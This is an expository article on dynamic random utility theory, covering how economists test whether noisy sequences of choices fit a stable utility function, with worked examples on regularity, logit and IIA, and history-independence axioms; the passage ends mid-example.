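# Testing whether sequential choices fit a stable utility function under stochastic noise

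## What a stable utility function means when choices are noisy

Random utility theory describes choices that look random to an observer although the agent has a reason for each of them. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every option, and chooses the option with the highest number. The observer doesn't see these numbers, which vary between occasions or between people. Dynamic random utility extends this account to sequences of choices, in which today's numbers may resemble yesterday's. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) gave the first axioms that characterise the general model. Choice probabilities satisfy these axioms exactly when such an agent could have produced them, whatever form her utilities take and however they change over time.

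Suppose an agent picks x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday. If a stable utility means one ranking that never changes, these choices show that she doesn't have one, unless she is indifferent and broke the tie differently each day. But her liking for x may fluctuate from day to day around a constant average. She may have read something about y on Monday night or grown tired of x, or she may have no ranking at all and toss a coin. Both choices fit all of these explanations. An observer who wants to show that she has no stable utility must first specify what about her is supposed to stay the same.

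### Menus, lotteries, choice rules and histories

A menu is the finite set of options from which the agent chooses at one moment. Some options are sure things and others are lotteries, which yield stated outcomes with stated probabilities, for instance a ticket that pays 50 tokens with probability one half and nothing otherwise. A stochastic choice rule, written ρ, gives the probability with which the agent chooses each option from each menu, so that ρ(p; A) is the probability of p from the menu A. In a random utility model these probabilities come from a fixed distribution μ over utility functions. Leaving ties aside,

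ρ(p; A) = μ(U(p) ≥ U(q) for every q in A).

If the utility functions that rank x above y have a total probability of 80%, the agent chooses x from {x, y} 80% of the time. For lotteries, Frick and colleagues assume U is an expected utility, so the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A history lists the menus the agent has faced so far and the option she chose from each. It records which lottery she chose and leaves out the prize she happened to receive. After one choice, of p₀ from A₀, the observer describes the next one by a conditional probability:

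ρ₁(p₁; A₁ | A₀, p₀) = μ(U₁ ranks p₁ highest in A₁, given that U₀ ranks p₀ highest in A₀).

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki's slides on *Dynamic Random Utility* give an invented example of shoppers who choose between brands x and y in two successive periods. In the first period, 80% buy x and 20% buy y. In the second, 90% of those who bought x buy it again, but only 40% of those who bought y do, and the other 60% switch to x.

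### What can stay fixed

Four different claims go by the name of a stable utility, and the shoppers' tree is compatible with only two of them.

The strictest claim is that an agent has one utility function and maximises it every time, without noise. Economists test this claim in a framework that goes back to Samuelson (1938) and Afriat (1967) and needs only one consumer's choices over time. Apart from ties, a fixed utility rules out reversals like the one between Monday and Tuesday. It also rules out cycles, such as picking x over y, y over z and z over x. In the tree, 8% of all shoppers go from x to y (a tenth of the 80%) and 12% go from y to x (six tenths of the 20%). Together, a fifth of shoppers reverse their choice between the same two brands, which could not happen if they all maximised fixed utilities without noise.

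Adding noise weakens this requirement. The agent's score for x is then a constant plus a shock, with a new shock each day that is independent of earlier ones. Reversals become ordinary, but her past choices cannot help predict her next one, since, as Frick and colleagues note, utilities that are independent and identically distributed over time leave no history dependence. If all shoppers shared the same constants, the share choosing x would be the same after both histories, not 90% after one and 60% after the other.

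Shoppers may have different constant probabilities, in which case a past purchase does help predict the next, because it is evidence of what sort of shopper made it. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (De Paula and Tamer, 2026) analyses a model of this kind, in which each individual has her own stable probability of taking an option and her successive choices are independent draws given that probability. This model still restricts the data. A shopper who buys x with constant probability p is as likely to buy x and then y as y and then x, since both orders have probability p(1 − p). The two orders must therefore be equally common in any mixture of such shoppers. In the tree, the two orders occur 8% and 12% of the time, so they don't fit this model. With real purchases, one would also have to check whether sampling error could explain a gap of that size.

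Another claim is that the agent has a fixed taste but does not know it, and chooses by her current expectation of it. This is the Bayesian evolving beliefs model (BEB), in which all change comes from learning. It restricts choices only mildly. A rational learner's belief tomorrow must on average equal her belief today, so she cannot be certain now that she will come to the opposite view. If some shoppers chose x when y was also on offer, and then faced only x and y, at least a few of them would have to choose x again. In the tree, 90% of the x buyers and 40% of the y buyers repeat their choice, so these choices fit the model even though most of the y buyers switch. For example, a shopper who rates y one point above x can have a 60% chance of finding x better by one point, as long as she finds y better by four in the other 40% of cases (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1).

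The loosest claim lets utilities follow a random process with any correlation over time, and requires only that the probability of each possible path of utilities stay fixed. Frick and colleagues call the version for lotteries and decision trees dynamic random expected utility (DREU). An agent of this type may change her ranking every day, be short-sighted or give in to temptation, but the menus she meets must not affect the process. So if chance decides which shoppers meet which stock, the share who buy x this week cannot depend on which brands the shop will stock next week. The tree has only one menu in each period, so any figures in it would be consistent with this claim.

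### Why one sequence cannot refute a random process

If an agent's utility function can change every day, it can fit any record of her choices, including cycles. Suppose a year of her choices begins with x from {x, y} on Monday, y from {x, y} on Tuesday, and z from {y, z} on Wednesday. We can give her a utility function for each day that ranks that day's choice highest, and assign probability one to this sequence of functions. The same method works for a large population in which everyone faces the same menus in the same order, because we can assign to each sequence of utility functions the share of people who made the matching choices.

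In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) state that their dynamic random utility model (DRUM), which covers finitely many options, menus and periods, places no restriction on choices along a single menu path. A menu path is an ordered list of menus, one for each period. A test of DRUM needs at least two paths, because the same distribution over utility sequences must then reproduce the choice frequencies on both. If each agent's utility is assumed to be constant over time, a single path can be enough for a test, because choice sequences that contain a cycle must then have probability zero.

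DRUM thus lies between two older frameworks. Samuelson and Afriat's framework uses one consumer's choices over time. It lets consumers differ in any way, and it is testable because it assumes that each consumer's utility never changes. McFadden and Richter's (1990) framework uses a cross-section, in which groups from one population face different menus. It tests whether a single distribution of utility functions could have generated the choice frequencies of all the groups. It doesn't require anyone's tastes to last beyond one choice, but it also makes no use of data showing that the same person made two of the choices. Kashaev and colleagues construct panels (data that follow the same people over several periods) in which each period alone fits random utility but the whole panel fits no random process of utilities. DRUM reduces to McFadden and Richter's model when there is one period, and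 to Samuelson and Afriat's when utilities are constant over time.

Kashaev and colleagues analysed an experiment that shows the difference between a fixed utility and a fixed process. On the online platform Mechanical Turk, 2,135 participants chose between lotteries two at a time. Three lotteries made three pairs, and each participant saw every pair once in random order, giving six possible menu paths. About 8% of the participants chose in a cycle, so noiseless maximisation of fixed utilities fails for the sample as a whole. The test did not reject DRUM. Its p-value was 0.72, meaning that if the model were true, data at least this far from it would turn up about 72% of the time. Kashaev and colleagues did reject the narrower version in which every utility is an expected utility.

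The other 92% may not have fixed utilities either. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, only two of which are cycles, so a participant who tossed a coin each time would pass three times out of four. Kashaev and colleagues acknowledge that this individual test has low power. Tests on household data are also weak when prices hardly move. *It's complicated* (2026) tests whether people have the same preferences as singles and as members of a couple. In the LISS panel for 2009, 2010 and 2012, the test rejects stable preferences with a p-value of 0.000 to three decimals. In a Russian panel for 2012 to 2014, the p-value is 0.138, but prices varied too little over those three consecutive years for purchases to provide strong evidence against the hypothesis.

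### Revealing a taste and changing it

Frick and colleagues introduce history dependence with a voting example. People who voted Republican in 2016 are more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than people who voted Democrat in 2016. One explanation is that political preferences persist, and the 2016 vote reveals to the observer which preference a person already had. Another is that voting for a party strengthens a person's attachment to it. Their slides, following Heckman (1981), call the first mechanism choice dependence and the second consumption dependence. Consumption dependence also covers habits, a desire for variety, and learning through experimentation.

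Persistent differences in taste can produce the same voting frequencies as an effect of one vote on the next. Suppose half of the voters vote Republican with probability 0.9 in every election and the other half with probability 0.1, with no effect of one vote on the next. Among those who voted Republican in 2016, the share who do so again is (0.9² + 0.1²)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 82%. Among those who voted Democrat, it is 18%. Now suppose all voters start out identical and undecided at fifty-fifty, and the first vote itself gives them an 82% chance of repeating it. The frequencies are exactly the same. A third election would separate these two explanations. After two Republican votes, the fixed types vote Republican again 89% of the time, while voters who respond only to their last vote still do so 82% of the time. But a defender of persistent tastes can then propose that preferences survive from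 one election to the next with probability 0.82, regardless of any vote, and the frequencies match again. However long the record, if it follows only one menu path, both kinds of explanation can be made to fit it.

DREU and DRUM assume that utilities evolve exogenously, so a past choice is evidence about the agent's utility but does not affect it. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) makes the same distinction for continuous-time models and proves that feedback from behaviour to preferences can produce choice patterns that no dynamic random utility model can.

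Variation in menus makes it possible to test the assumption that purchases only reveal tastes and don't change them. In the two-brand example, if some shops picked by chance had stocked only x in the first period, buying x there would reveal nothing about a shopper's tastes. Under the assumption, 84% of these shoppers should buy x in the second period, the average over the whole population (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6). A clearly higher share would suggest that having x at home makes people want more of it. Lotteries offer a second check, which the slides state as an axiom. When several people choose the same ticket, which pays either x or y, they reveal the same thing about themselves, and chance alone decides who gets what. If choices only reveal tastes, the winners of x and the winners of y must later choose alike, so a history can leave the prize out.

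### Many agents once, or one agent many times

The probabilities in a stochastic choice rule are long-run frequencies, taken either across many people or across repeated choices by one person. Frick and colleagues have in mind a large population in which every person goes through each decision tree once. The people differ, their utilities evolve independently of each other, and the observer knows each person's history of choices but not who she is. The same mathematics applies to a single agent who goes through each tree repeatedly, provided that her utilities follow the same process on every run.

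Data from a single period cannot distinguish the two readings. If 80% of purchases are of x, four shoppers in five may prefer x, or every shopper may have an 80% chance of preferring it on a given day. De Paula and Tamer make the corresponding point about a cross-section of treatment choices, where a model with fixed individual responses and a model with individual probabilities imply the same averages. Repeated choices can separate the two if each person's probability stays constant and her draws are independent. For example, 80% of shoppers will buy x twice in a row if four in five always buy it, but only 64% will if everyone has an independent 80% chance each time. Two choices per person identify the averages of p and p², where p is a person's probability of choosing x, and longer panels identify more of the distribution of p. Without such restrictions, any panel can be redescribed as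 a population of people whose whole sequence of choices was settled in advance, and de Paula and Tamer say explicitly that their tests do not cover this unrestricted form of determinism.

Economists mostly have population data, from household surveys, shop scanners and experiments with many participants. A good fit to such data supports a claim about the population, whose members may have quite different processes. To test a single agent who chose x on Monday and y on Tuesday, an observer would need many such pairs of days, along more than one menu path, with each pair starting from the same conditions. That is hard to arrange with a person, because by the second week she remembers the first. If the memory affects what she wants, the second week continues the same history and is not a fresh draw from the same process.

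## Conditions on a single random choice

If an agent maximises a random utility in every period, her choices in any single period must be consistent with random utility maximisation, however her utilities are linked over time. The conditions for this one-period case go back to Block and Marschak (1960), and Frick and colleagues build their dynamic axioms on a version for lotteries. Most of these conditions compare how often options are chosen from different menus, assuming that the same distribution of utility functions applies to every menu.

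### Adding an option

Regularity means that adding an option to a menu never raises the share of another option:

if A ⊆ A′, then ρ(x; A) ≥ ρ(x; A′) for every x in A.

This holds because any utility function that ranks x highest in the larger menu A′ also ranks it highest in the smaller menu A.

Shoppers can break this condition. Suppose 40% of buyers choose camera a, which takes better pictures, over the cheaper camera b. The shop then adds camera c, which costs more than a and takes worse pictures. Nobody buys c, but a's share rises to 50%. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) reported this kind of pattern, the attraction effect, in which an inferior option draws buyers to the one it resembles. Frick and colleagues cite it as behaviour that random utility rules out. Under random utility, anyone who picks a from the three cameras must rank a above b, so a's share cannot rise above 40%.

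When there are only three options in total and the observer sees choices from every menu, regularity is also sufficient for random utility, but with four options it isn't. Suppose x is chosen 50% of the time from {x, y}, {x, y, z} and {x, y, w}, but only 30% of the time from {x, y, z, w}. The share of x never rises when options are added, and one can fill in the remaining shares so that regularity holds everywhere. Yet no random utility model fits. Adding z alone doesn't lower x's share, so nobody who prefers x to y prefers z to x. The same is true of w, so x's share would still be 50% with both on the menu.

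The Block–Marschak inequalities catch such cases. Let X be the set of all options. For every menu A and every x in A, they require

Σ (−1)^|B∖A| ρ(x; B) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all menus B that contain A, and |B∖A| is the number of options in B but not in A. Under random utility, the sum is the probability that x beats everything else in A and loses to everything outside A. In the example, with A = {x, y}, it is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, and no group of people can make up minus 20% of a population. Block and Marschak showed that random utility implies these inequalities. Falmagne (1978) showed the converse, that shares which satisfy all of them come from some distribution over rankings, provided that the observer has the shares for every menu. There is one inequality for each option in each menu, which makes 32 for four options and 5,120 for ten.

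### When the observer sees only pairs

Many experiments offer two options at a time. Regularity can't be tested with such data, because no pair contains another pair. The remaining condition applies to three pairs at once.

Suppose people choose x over y 80% of the time, y over z 80% of the time, and z over x 50% of the time. These shares sum to 2.1. But at most two of the three preferences can hold in any one ranking, since all three together would put x above itself. If the choices came from a distribution over utility functions, the shares would sum to the average number of these preferences that hold in a ranking, which is at most 2, so no such distribution can produce these choices.

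Kashaev and colleagues write the same restriction as the triangle condition,

ρ(x; {x, y}) + ρ(y; {y, z}) − ρ(x; {x, z}) ≥ 0,

which must hold whichever way one assigns the three labels. Anyone who ranks x above z must rank x above y or y above z, so the first two shares together are at least as large as the third. In the example, the breach appears when x and z swap places. Half of the people choose z over x, but only 20% choose z over y and only 20% choose y over x, which accounts for at most 40%. For three options that the observer sees only in pairs, Kashaev and colleagues state that the triangle condition is equivalent to random utility; they also derive versions for several periods.

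If the experimenter then offered all three options together, these people would have to violate regularity. Regularity would cap y's share at 20% (its share against x), z's at 20% (its share against y) and x's at 50% (its share against z). These caps add up to 90%, but the shares in any menu must add up to 100%.

If 80% of people choose x over y and 80% choose y over z, the condition still allows the share choosing x over z to be anything from 60% to 100%. It is 60% if three people in five have the ranking x > y > z, one in five has y > z > x, and one in five has z > x > y.

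### The logit rule

Applied work usually narrows this range by assuming a particular form of noise. Under the logit rule, known in machine learning as softmax, each option has a fixed score v(x), and choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score divided by a noise scale s:

ρ(x; A) = exp(v(x)/s) / Σ exp(v(y)/s), with the sum over all y in A.

The agent almost always takes the option with the highest score when s is close to zero, and her choices approach an even split as s grows.

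This rule is a random utility model. Suppose the utility of each option is v(x) + s·ε(x), where the shocks ε are independent of each other and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which a shock falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Write a(y) for exp(v(y)/s) and T for the sum of a(y) over the menu. After division by s, the utility of y falls below t with probability exp(−a(y)e^(−t)). For x to win with a utility of exactly t, x must land at t and every other option must land below it. Multiplying the density for x by the probabilities for the others gives

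a(x) e^(−t) exp(−T e^(−t)).

The integral of this expression over all t is a(x)/T, which is the logit formula.

The formula has a consequence that random utility in general lacks. The ratio of two options' shares is exp((v(x) − v(y))/s), and nothing in this expression depends on what else is on the menu. This property is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):

ρ(x; A)/ρ(y; A) = ρ(x; B)/ρ(y; B) for all menus A and B that contain both x and y.

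Luce (1959) showed that, conversely, IIA implies the logit formula when every option has a positive share. With s = 1, each option's score can be the logarithm of its share in the full set X. Under IIA, the shares in any smaller menu keep the same proportions, so the logit formula reproduces them.

IIA is a strong assumption. In the example with pairs, if the odds are 4 to 1 for x over y and 4 to 1 for y over z, IIA requires odds of 16 to 1 for x over z. A logit agent must therefore choose x over z 94% of the time, whereas random utility allows any share of 60% or more.

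In the standard counterexample to IIA, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. IIA keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus riders at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally good, so the logit rule gives each of the three options a third. This implies that a third of the drivers would switch to a bus just because a second colour was available. It is far more plausible that half still drive and a quarter take each bus, which violates IIA because the ratio of drivers to red-bus riders is then 2 to 1. But neither existing option's share has risen, since the red bus fell from 50% to 25% and the car stayed at 50%. The shares also fit a simple random utility model in which half of the commuters rank the car first, and the others rank both buses above it and split evenly between the colours. In this model the two buses share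 a shock, whereas logit makes every shock independent.

A violation of IIA therefore refutes logit but not random utility in general. The attraction effect refutes both, because it violates regularity, which every random utility model must satisfy, including logit. Logit's regularity follows from its formula, in which a new option adds a positive term to the denominator and so lowers every existing share.

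IIA and regularity also differ in what population data can show about individuals. Suppose all commuters follow the logit rule, but half have odds of 99 to 1 for the car against either bus, and the other half have odds of 99 to 1 for either bus against the car. With one bus, the car gets 50%. With two, it gets 99/101 of the first group and 1/199 of the second, or about 49% overall. Every commuter satisfies IIA, but the population violates it, because the car's odds against either bus are even when that bus is the only one and about 2 to 1 when both are available. In contrast, if each person's shares satisfy regularity, so do the population's. So if the same people face both menus and their combined shares violate regularity, some of them must violate it individually.

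### Why the theory uses lotteries

Even a complete set of choice shares from finite menus may not determine the distribution of utilities. Suppose half of one population ranks four options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the other half ranks them x, w, z, y. In a second population, half rank them w, x, z, y and half rank them x, w, y, z. People who prefer w to x also prefer y to z in the first population, but prefer z to y in the second. The two populations still produce the same shares from every menu. If w and x are both available, each gets 50%. If only one of them is available, everyone chooses it. If the menu contains only y and z, each gets 50%.

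Choices among lotteries do distinguish the two populations. Each person chooses one of four tickets, each giving equal chances of two prizes: w or y, w or z, x or y, and x or z. If people maximise expected utility, half of the first population chooses the ticket for w or y, and the other half chooses the ticket for x or z. In the second population, half choose the ticket for w or z, and the other half choose the ticket for x or y.

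More generally, a person would choose p from A and q from B if and only if they would choose the half-half mixture of p and q from the menu of all half-half mixtures of a lottery in A with a lottery in B, so one choice from the mixed menu reveals the choices from both A and B. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) use this equivalence in the proofs in *Supplement to “Dynamic Random Utility”*. This equivalence helps explain why a few simple conditions on lotteries can replace the long list of Block–Marschak inequalities.

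### Five conditions for random expected utility

Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, identified four conditions for choices among lotteries, and Frick and colleagues add a fifth. One of the four is regularity, which is the same as before except that the options are lotteries. If 30% of people choose a particular ticket out of three, at least 30% must choose it when the seller withdraws one of the other two.

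Linearity carries the independence axiom of expected utility over to choice probabilities. For any lottery q and any λ strictly between 0 and 1,

ρ(p; A) = ρ(λp + (1 − λ)q; λA + (1 − λ){q}).

The menu on the right replaces every lottery in A with a compound lottery that gives the original with probability λ and q otherwise. Since q enters every option in the same way, it shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose 70% of people prefer 30 tokens for sure to an 80% chance of 40. If λ is 1/4 and q pays nothing, the options become a 25% chance of 30 tokens and a 20% chance of 40, and linearity requires that 70% still choose the first. In experiments, many people instead switch to the larger prize when both chances are small, a pattern closely related to Allais's paradox. They may still be maximising a random utility, but not an expected utility.

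Extremeness means that the agent chooses only extreme points of the menu, written ext A, which are the lotteries that are not mixtures of others on offer:

ρ(ext A; A) = 1.

Suppose a menu contains a ticket for x, a ticket for y, and a third ticket that gives x or y depending on a coin toss. The expected utility of the third is the average of the other two, so it can't be the single best option. An agent who takes the third ticket because they like to leave the decision to a coin breaks this condition.

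An agent who likes x and y equally is indifferent among all three tickets. In the model, she breaks the tie with a second random expected utility function, which again ranks the coin toss between the other two. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006) proves that choices made with such tie-breakers still satisfy all four original conditions.

These conditions also distinguish random expected utility from a logit rule whose scores are expected utilities. Suppose p has a score of 2 and q a score of 1, with s = 1. A logit agent chooses p over q about 73% of the time. If both tickets are mixed half and half with the same third lottery, the difference in scores falls to 0.5 and she chooses the mixture containing p only 62% of the time, which violates linearity. If a coin toss between p and q is added to the original menu, its score is 1.5 and she chooses it about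 31% of the time, which violates extremeness. The agent is still a random utility maximiser and satisfies regularity. However, her Gumbel shock is added to each ticket as a whole, not to the utilities of its prizes, so her utility for a mixture is not the average of her utilities for its parts.

Mixture continuity excludes certain jumps. For any two menus A and A′, let αA + (1 − α)A′ be the menu of all mixtures that give a lottery from A with probability α and a lottery from A′ otherwise. The condition is that

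ρ(·; αA + (1 − α)A′) is continuous in α.

Requiring continuity for every small change to a menu would be too strong, because random expected utility allows some jumps. Suppose an agent cares only about money and is indifferent between 50 tokens in a red envelope and 50 in a blue one, so she takes each half the time. If the red envelope alone gains even a tiny chance of holding 60 tokens, she always takes it. Mixing menus doesn't produce this jump, because it combines every lottery in one menu with every lottery in the other. If the menu of two envelopes is mixed with a small weight on a menu offering 60 tokens or nothing, she has four options, since each colour comes with a small chance of 60 tokens or the same chance of nothing. She chooses the chance of 60 tokens and still splits evenly between the colours. She would violate mixture continuity if she split evenly between the original two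 envelopes but always chose red from the four options, however small the weight on the second menu.

Finiteness limits how many different utility functions the agent can have. There must be a number K such that every menu A has a subset B of at most K lotteries with the following property: for every p in A outside B,

there are pⁿ → p and Bⁿ → B with ρ(pⁿ; {pⁿ} ∪ Bⁿ) = 0 for all n.

The arrows stand for convergence in mixture, which means mixing each lottery with others whose weight shrinks to zero. K lotteries are enough to beat all the rest. If the agent has three possible utility functions and faces a hundred tickets, it will choose one of three tickets, a favourite for each function, unless another ticket ties with a favourite. The small adjustments break these ties by making the favourite strictly better than a ticket that had equalled it.

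An observer can detect a breach of regularity, linearity or extremeness with a few menus and enough choices. No finite set of observations can contradict mixture continuity or finiteness taken alone, because mixture continuity concerns limits and the K in finiteness can always be larger than the number of options anyone has tried. Finiteness may also be an unwanted restriction, since it excludes a population whose attitudes to risk vary along a continuous scale. Frick and colleagues adopt the underlying assumption for tractability.

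### From the conditions to a distribution of utilities

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that, for a finite set of prizes, a stochastic choice rule maximises some random expected utility if and only if it satisfies regularity, linearity, extremeness and mixture continuity. An observer who confirmed these four conditions on all menus could conclude that such a model fits without knowing anything about the agent's tastes.

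In a dynamic model, a choice today can determine both what the agent consumes now and which menu she faces tomorrow, so each outcome pairs a consumption with a menu. Since there are infinitely many lotteries, there are infinitely many menus, and the set of outcomes is infinite in every period but the last. Theorem 0 of Frick and colleagues covers this case because it allows the outcomes to form any separable metric space, which is a set with a notion of distance in which some countable list of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. On such a space, a stochastic choice rule satisfies all five conditions if and only if it has a random expected utility representation with finitely many distinct utility functions. The fifth condition slightly modifies one from Ahn and Sarver (2013).

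To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Frick and colleagues first consider lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, where Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem gives a distribution over utility functions. They do this for every finite set. The resulting distributions agree wherever they overlap, because they all come from the same choice rule, so they combine into one distribution over utilities on the whole space. Finiteness then implies that this distribution has at most K different preferences in its support. If there were K + 1, one could build a menu of K + 1 lotteries in which each preference has a different strict favourite. Each lottery would then be chosen with positive probability against the other K, which contradicts Finiteness. Finally, they assign each preference its probability and use any randomness remaining within it as the tie-breaking rule.

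The theorem doesn't guarantee that the utility functions are continuous. With infinitely many outcomes, an agent could satisfy all five conditions and still value two nearly identical outcomes very differently. To exclude this, Frick and colleagues also require choice probabilities to vary continuously across menus without ties.

In a sequence of choices, these conditions apply to people with the same history, and an observer who ignores histories can find apparent violations even when the conditions hold. Frick and colleagues give a stylised example with two elementary schools. Parents at the first can choose between care at home, a private after-school centre and a basic school-run programme. Parents at the second have only the first two options. At the first school, 30% of parents choose the private centre, compared with 20% at the second, even though parents at the first have an extra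 option. This would violate regularity if parents at both schools had the same distribution of tastes. But the parents chose the schools, and those who find care at home costly may have favoured the one with more alternatives to it.

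## Which past choices must predict the same later behaviour

The conditions on single choices apply separately to each group of people who share a history, so they don't restrict how one group's behaviour relates to another's. Frick and colleagues connect the groups by assuming that a past choice matters only because of what it reveals about the agent's utility, so the agent must behave the same way after any two histories that reveal the same thing. Buyers of x and buyers of y may still differ by any amount next week, since they have revealed different things about themselves.

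### The probability of a choice given a history

In dynamic random expected utility (DREU), a state of the world ω settles the agent's utility function in every period and how she would break any tie. Ω is the set of all states, and μ assigns probabilities to sets of states. For a lottery pₜ in a menu Aₜ, the choice event C(pₜ, Aₜ) contains every state in which the agent would choose pₜ from Aₜ. Ties aside,

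C(pₜ, Aₜ) = {ω : Uₜ(ω) ranks pₜ highest in Aₜ}.

A history hᵗ⁻¹ = (A₀, p₀, …, Aₜ₋₁, pₜ₋₁) tells the observer that all of its choice events have occurred:

C(hᵗ⁻¹) = C(p₀, A₀) ∩ … ∩ C(pₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁).

A set of choice data has a DREU representation if some probability μ and some process of expected utilities satisfy

ρₜ(pₜ; Aₜ | hᵗ⁻¹) = μ[C(pₜ, Aₜ) | C(hᵗ⁻¹)]

in every period, after every history that occurs with positive probability, and for every menu that can follow it. For the two-brand shoppers, the event of choosing x in both periods has probability 72% and the event of choosing x in the first has probability 80%, so the conditional probability is 72/80, or 90%.

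A lottery may lead to several menus for the next period, and the history event includes neither the menu that came up nor the prize.

The right-hand side of the definition depends on the history only through the event C(hᵗ⁻¹). So if two histories have the same event, or events that differ only by states of probability zero, the agent's later choice probabilities must be the same after both. An observer sees only menus and choice shares, not the events. Frick and colleagues' two history axioms cover cases where this evidence is enough to show that two histories reveal the same information.

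### An extra brand that takes no buyers from x

Contraction history independence compares a menu A₀ with a larger menu B₀. Suppose both contain p₀. Then

if A₀ ⊆ B₀ and ρ₀(p₀; A₀) = ρ₀(p₀; B₀), then ρ₁(·; A₁ | A₀, p₀) = ρ₁(·; A₁ | B₀, p₀),

for every menu A₁ that can follow both histories. The dot means that the equality holds for each option in A₁. The name refers to contracting B₀ to A₀ by removing options that made no difference to the share of p₀.

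Frick and colleagues illustrate the axiom with two shops that sell milk. Store A carries a non-organic brand x and an organic brand y. Store B normally carries the same two, but in week 0 it also has a second organic brand, z. At both stores, 80% of customers buy x. The other 20% buy y at store A, while at store B 15% buy y and 5% buy z. In week 1 both stores carry only x and y. They assume that each store keeps the same customers from week to week, and that tastes at the two stores follow the same random process.

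With three brands and no ties, a customer can have six rankings in week 0:

| Ranking in week 0 | Purchase at store A, from {x, y} | Purchase at store B, from {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|
| x > y > z | x | x |
| x > z > y | x | x |
| z > x > y | x | z |
| y > x > z | y | y |
| y > z > x | y | y |
| z > y > x | y | z |

Alice buys x at store A, so she has one of the first three rankings. Barbara buys x at store B, so she has one of the first two. Customers with the third ranking, z > x > y, would buy x at store A and z at store B, so if there were any, x would have a smaller share at store B. Since x has an 80% share at both stores, nobody has this ranking. Alice must therefore also have one of the first two rankings, and the observer should make the same prediction for her and Barbara. If 90% of x buyers at store A buy x again in week 1, then 90% of x buyers at store B must do so too.

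Frick and colleagues give the general proof in their slides, and it has the same structure. Anyone who would choose p₀ from the larger menu would also choose it from the smaller one, so C(p₀, B₀) is a subset of C(p₀, A₀). If the two events have the same probability, their difference has probability zero, so conditioning on either gives the same result.

Buyers of y at the two stores need not behave the same way later, because some customers who would buy y at store A buy z at store B. In the slides' figures, 40% of y buyers at store A buy y again. At store B, 35% of y buyers and 55% of z buyers buy y in week 1. These figures are consistent because every z buyer at store B must have the ranking z > y > x, and so would have bought y at store A. The y buyers at store A therefore correspond to the y and z buyers at store B combined, whose weighted average is (15 × 35% + 5 × 55%)/20 = 40%.

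### The mere exposure effect

The axiom would fail if Barbara's choice in week 1 depended on having seen brand z, which she didn't buy. Suppose 82% of x buyers at store B repeat their purchase, compared with 90% at store A. Perhaps seeing two organic brands side by side made organic milk seem more normal, and some customers then tried y. Frick and colleagues cite Zajonc (2001) for the mere exposure effect, in which an option's past availability alone influences later choices. They compare the axiom with regularity, which excludes the attraction effect within a single menu, whereas contraction history independence excludes a similar influence that appears only later.

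Habit can't explain the gap between 82% and 90% so easily. Alice and Barbara have both spent a week drinking x, so if drinking it strengthens their taste for it, the effect should be the same in both groups. The comparison can therefore separate the effect of seeing an option from the effect of consuming one. But differences between the stores could also explain the gap. Store B may attract more adventurous customers, or it may have put up a poster about organic farming along with brand z. An experimenter could deal with the difference in customers by randomly choosing who sees the third brand.

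*Assortment Optimization Under History-Dependent Effects* (2024) analyses purchases in a company cafeteria, using a logit model that adds effects of past menus to each dish's utility. The results suggest that past menus could influence which dish customers choose. This is weak evidence against contraction history independence, since a customer who saw fish on yesterday's menu may also have eaten it and want something else today. A test of the axiom would compare people who took the same dish from a shorter and a longer menu, and would need the same share of customers to choose that dish from each menu.

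### When the shares are only nearly equal

An exact match between two shares is rare in practice. In the supplement to their article, Frick and colleagues prove a version that needs no exact match. If B₀ contains A₀, then for every p₁ in A₁,

|ρ₁(p₁; A₁ | A₀, p₀) − ρ₁(p₁; A₁ | B₀, p₀)| ≤ 2·|1 − ρ₀(p₀; B₀)/ρ₀(p₀; A₀)|.

Suppose the third brand lowers x's share from 80% to 76%. The ratio of the shares is 0.95, so the bound is 10 percentage points. If 90% of x buyers at store A repeat their purchase, at least 80% of x buyers at store B must do so.

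The proof divides the people who would choose p₀ from A₀ into two groups. Let F be the event that the agent would choose p₀ from A₀, G the event that she would choose it from B₀ as well, and H the event that she would choose it from A₀ but not from B₀. Let E be the event that she later chooses p₁ from A₁. Then

μ(E|F) = μ(E|G)·μ(G|F) + μ(E|H)·μ(H|F).

If the extra options draw few people away from p₀, μ(H|F) is small and the people in H can't change the average much. In fact, subtracting μ(E|G) from both sides leaves

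μ(E|F) − μ(E|G) = μ(H|F)·[μ(E|H) − μ(E|G)].

The term in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the difference is at most μ(H|F), which equals 1 − ρ₀(p₀; B₀)/ρ₀(p₀; A₀). The inequality therefore holds even without the factor of 2, and the repeat rate at store B must be within five percentage points of 90%.

The purchase figures narrow the range further. Out of every 100 customers at store A, 80 buy x in week 0 and 72 of them buy it again. Brand z would draw away four of the 80, leaving 76. Of those 76, 68 buy x again if all four would have done so, and 72 if none would have. The repeat rate at store B must therefore lie between 89.5% and 94.7%, apart from sampling error.

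The approximate version matters most for choice rules that give every option a positive probability. Under the logit rule, any new option takes some share from all the others, so the exact axiom never applies to an expanded menu. The approximate version still applies, and it restricts behaviour most when the new option takes little share. Its proof doesn't use expected utility, so it holds for any dynamic random utility model, as Frick and colleagues note.

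With more than two periods, one can change a single past menu and keep the rest of the history unchanged. Among people with the same history up to that point, the same share must then pick the chosen option from the original menu as from the changed one. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) extends this axiom to choices whose payoffs depend on events the observer can also see, such as tomorrow's weather.

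### When a choice determines the next menu

Milk buyers face the same menu next week whatever they buy this week. In the example with two elementary schools, by contrast, the choice of school determines which after-school care options parents have later. At school 1, 10% of parents choose care at home (H), 30% choose the private centre (P) and 60% choose the school's own programme (S). At school 2, where only H and P are available, 80% choose H and 20% choose P.

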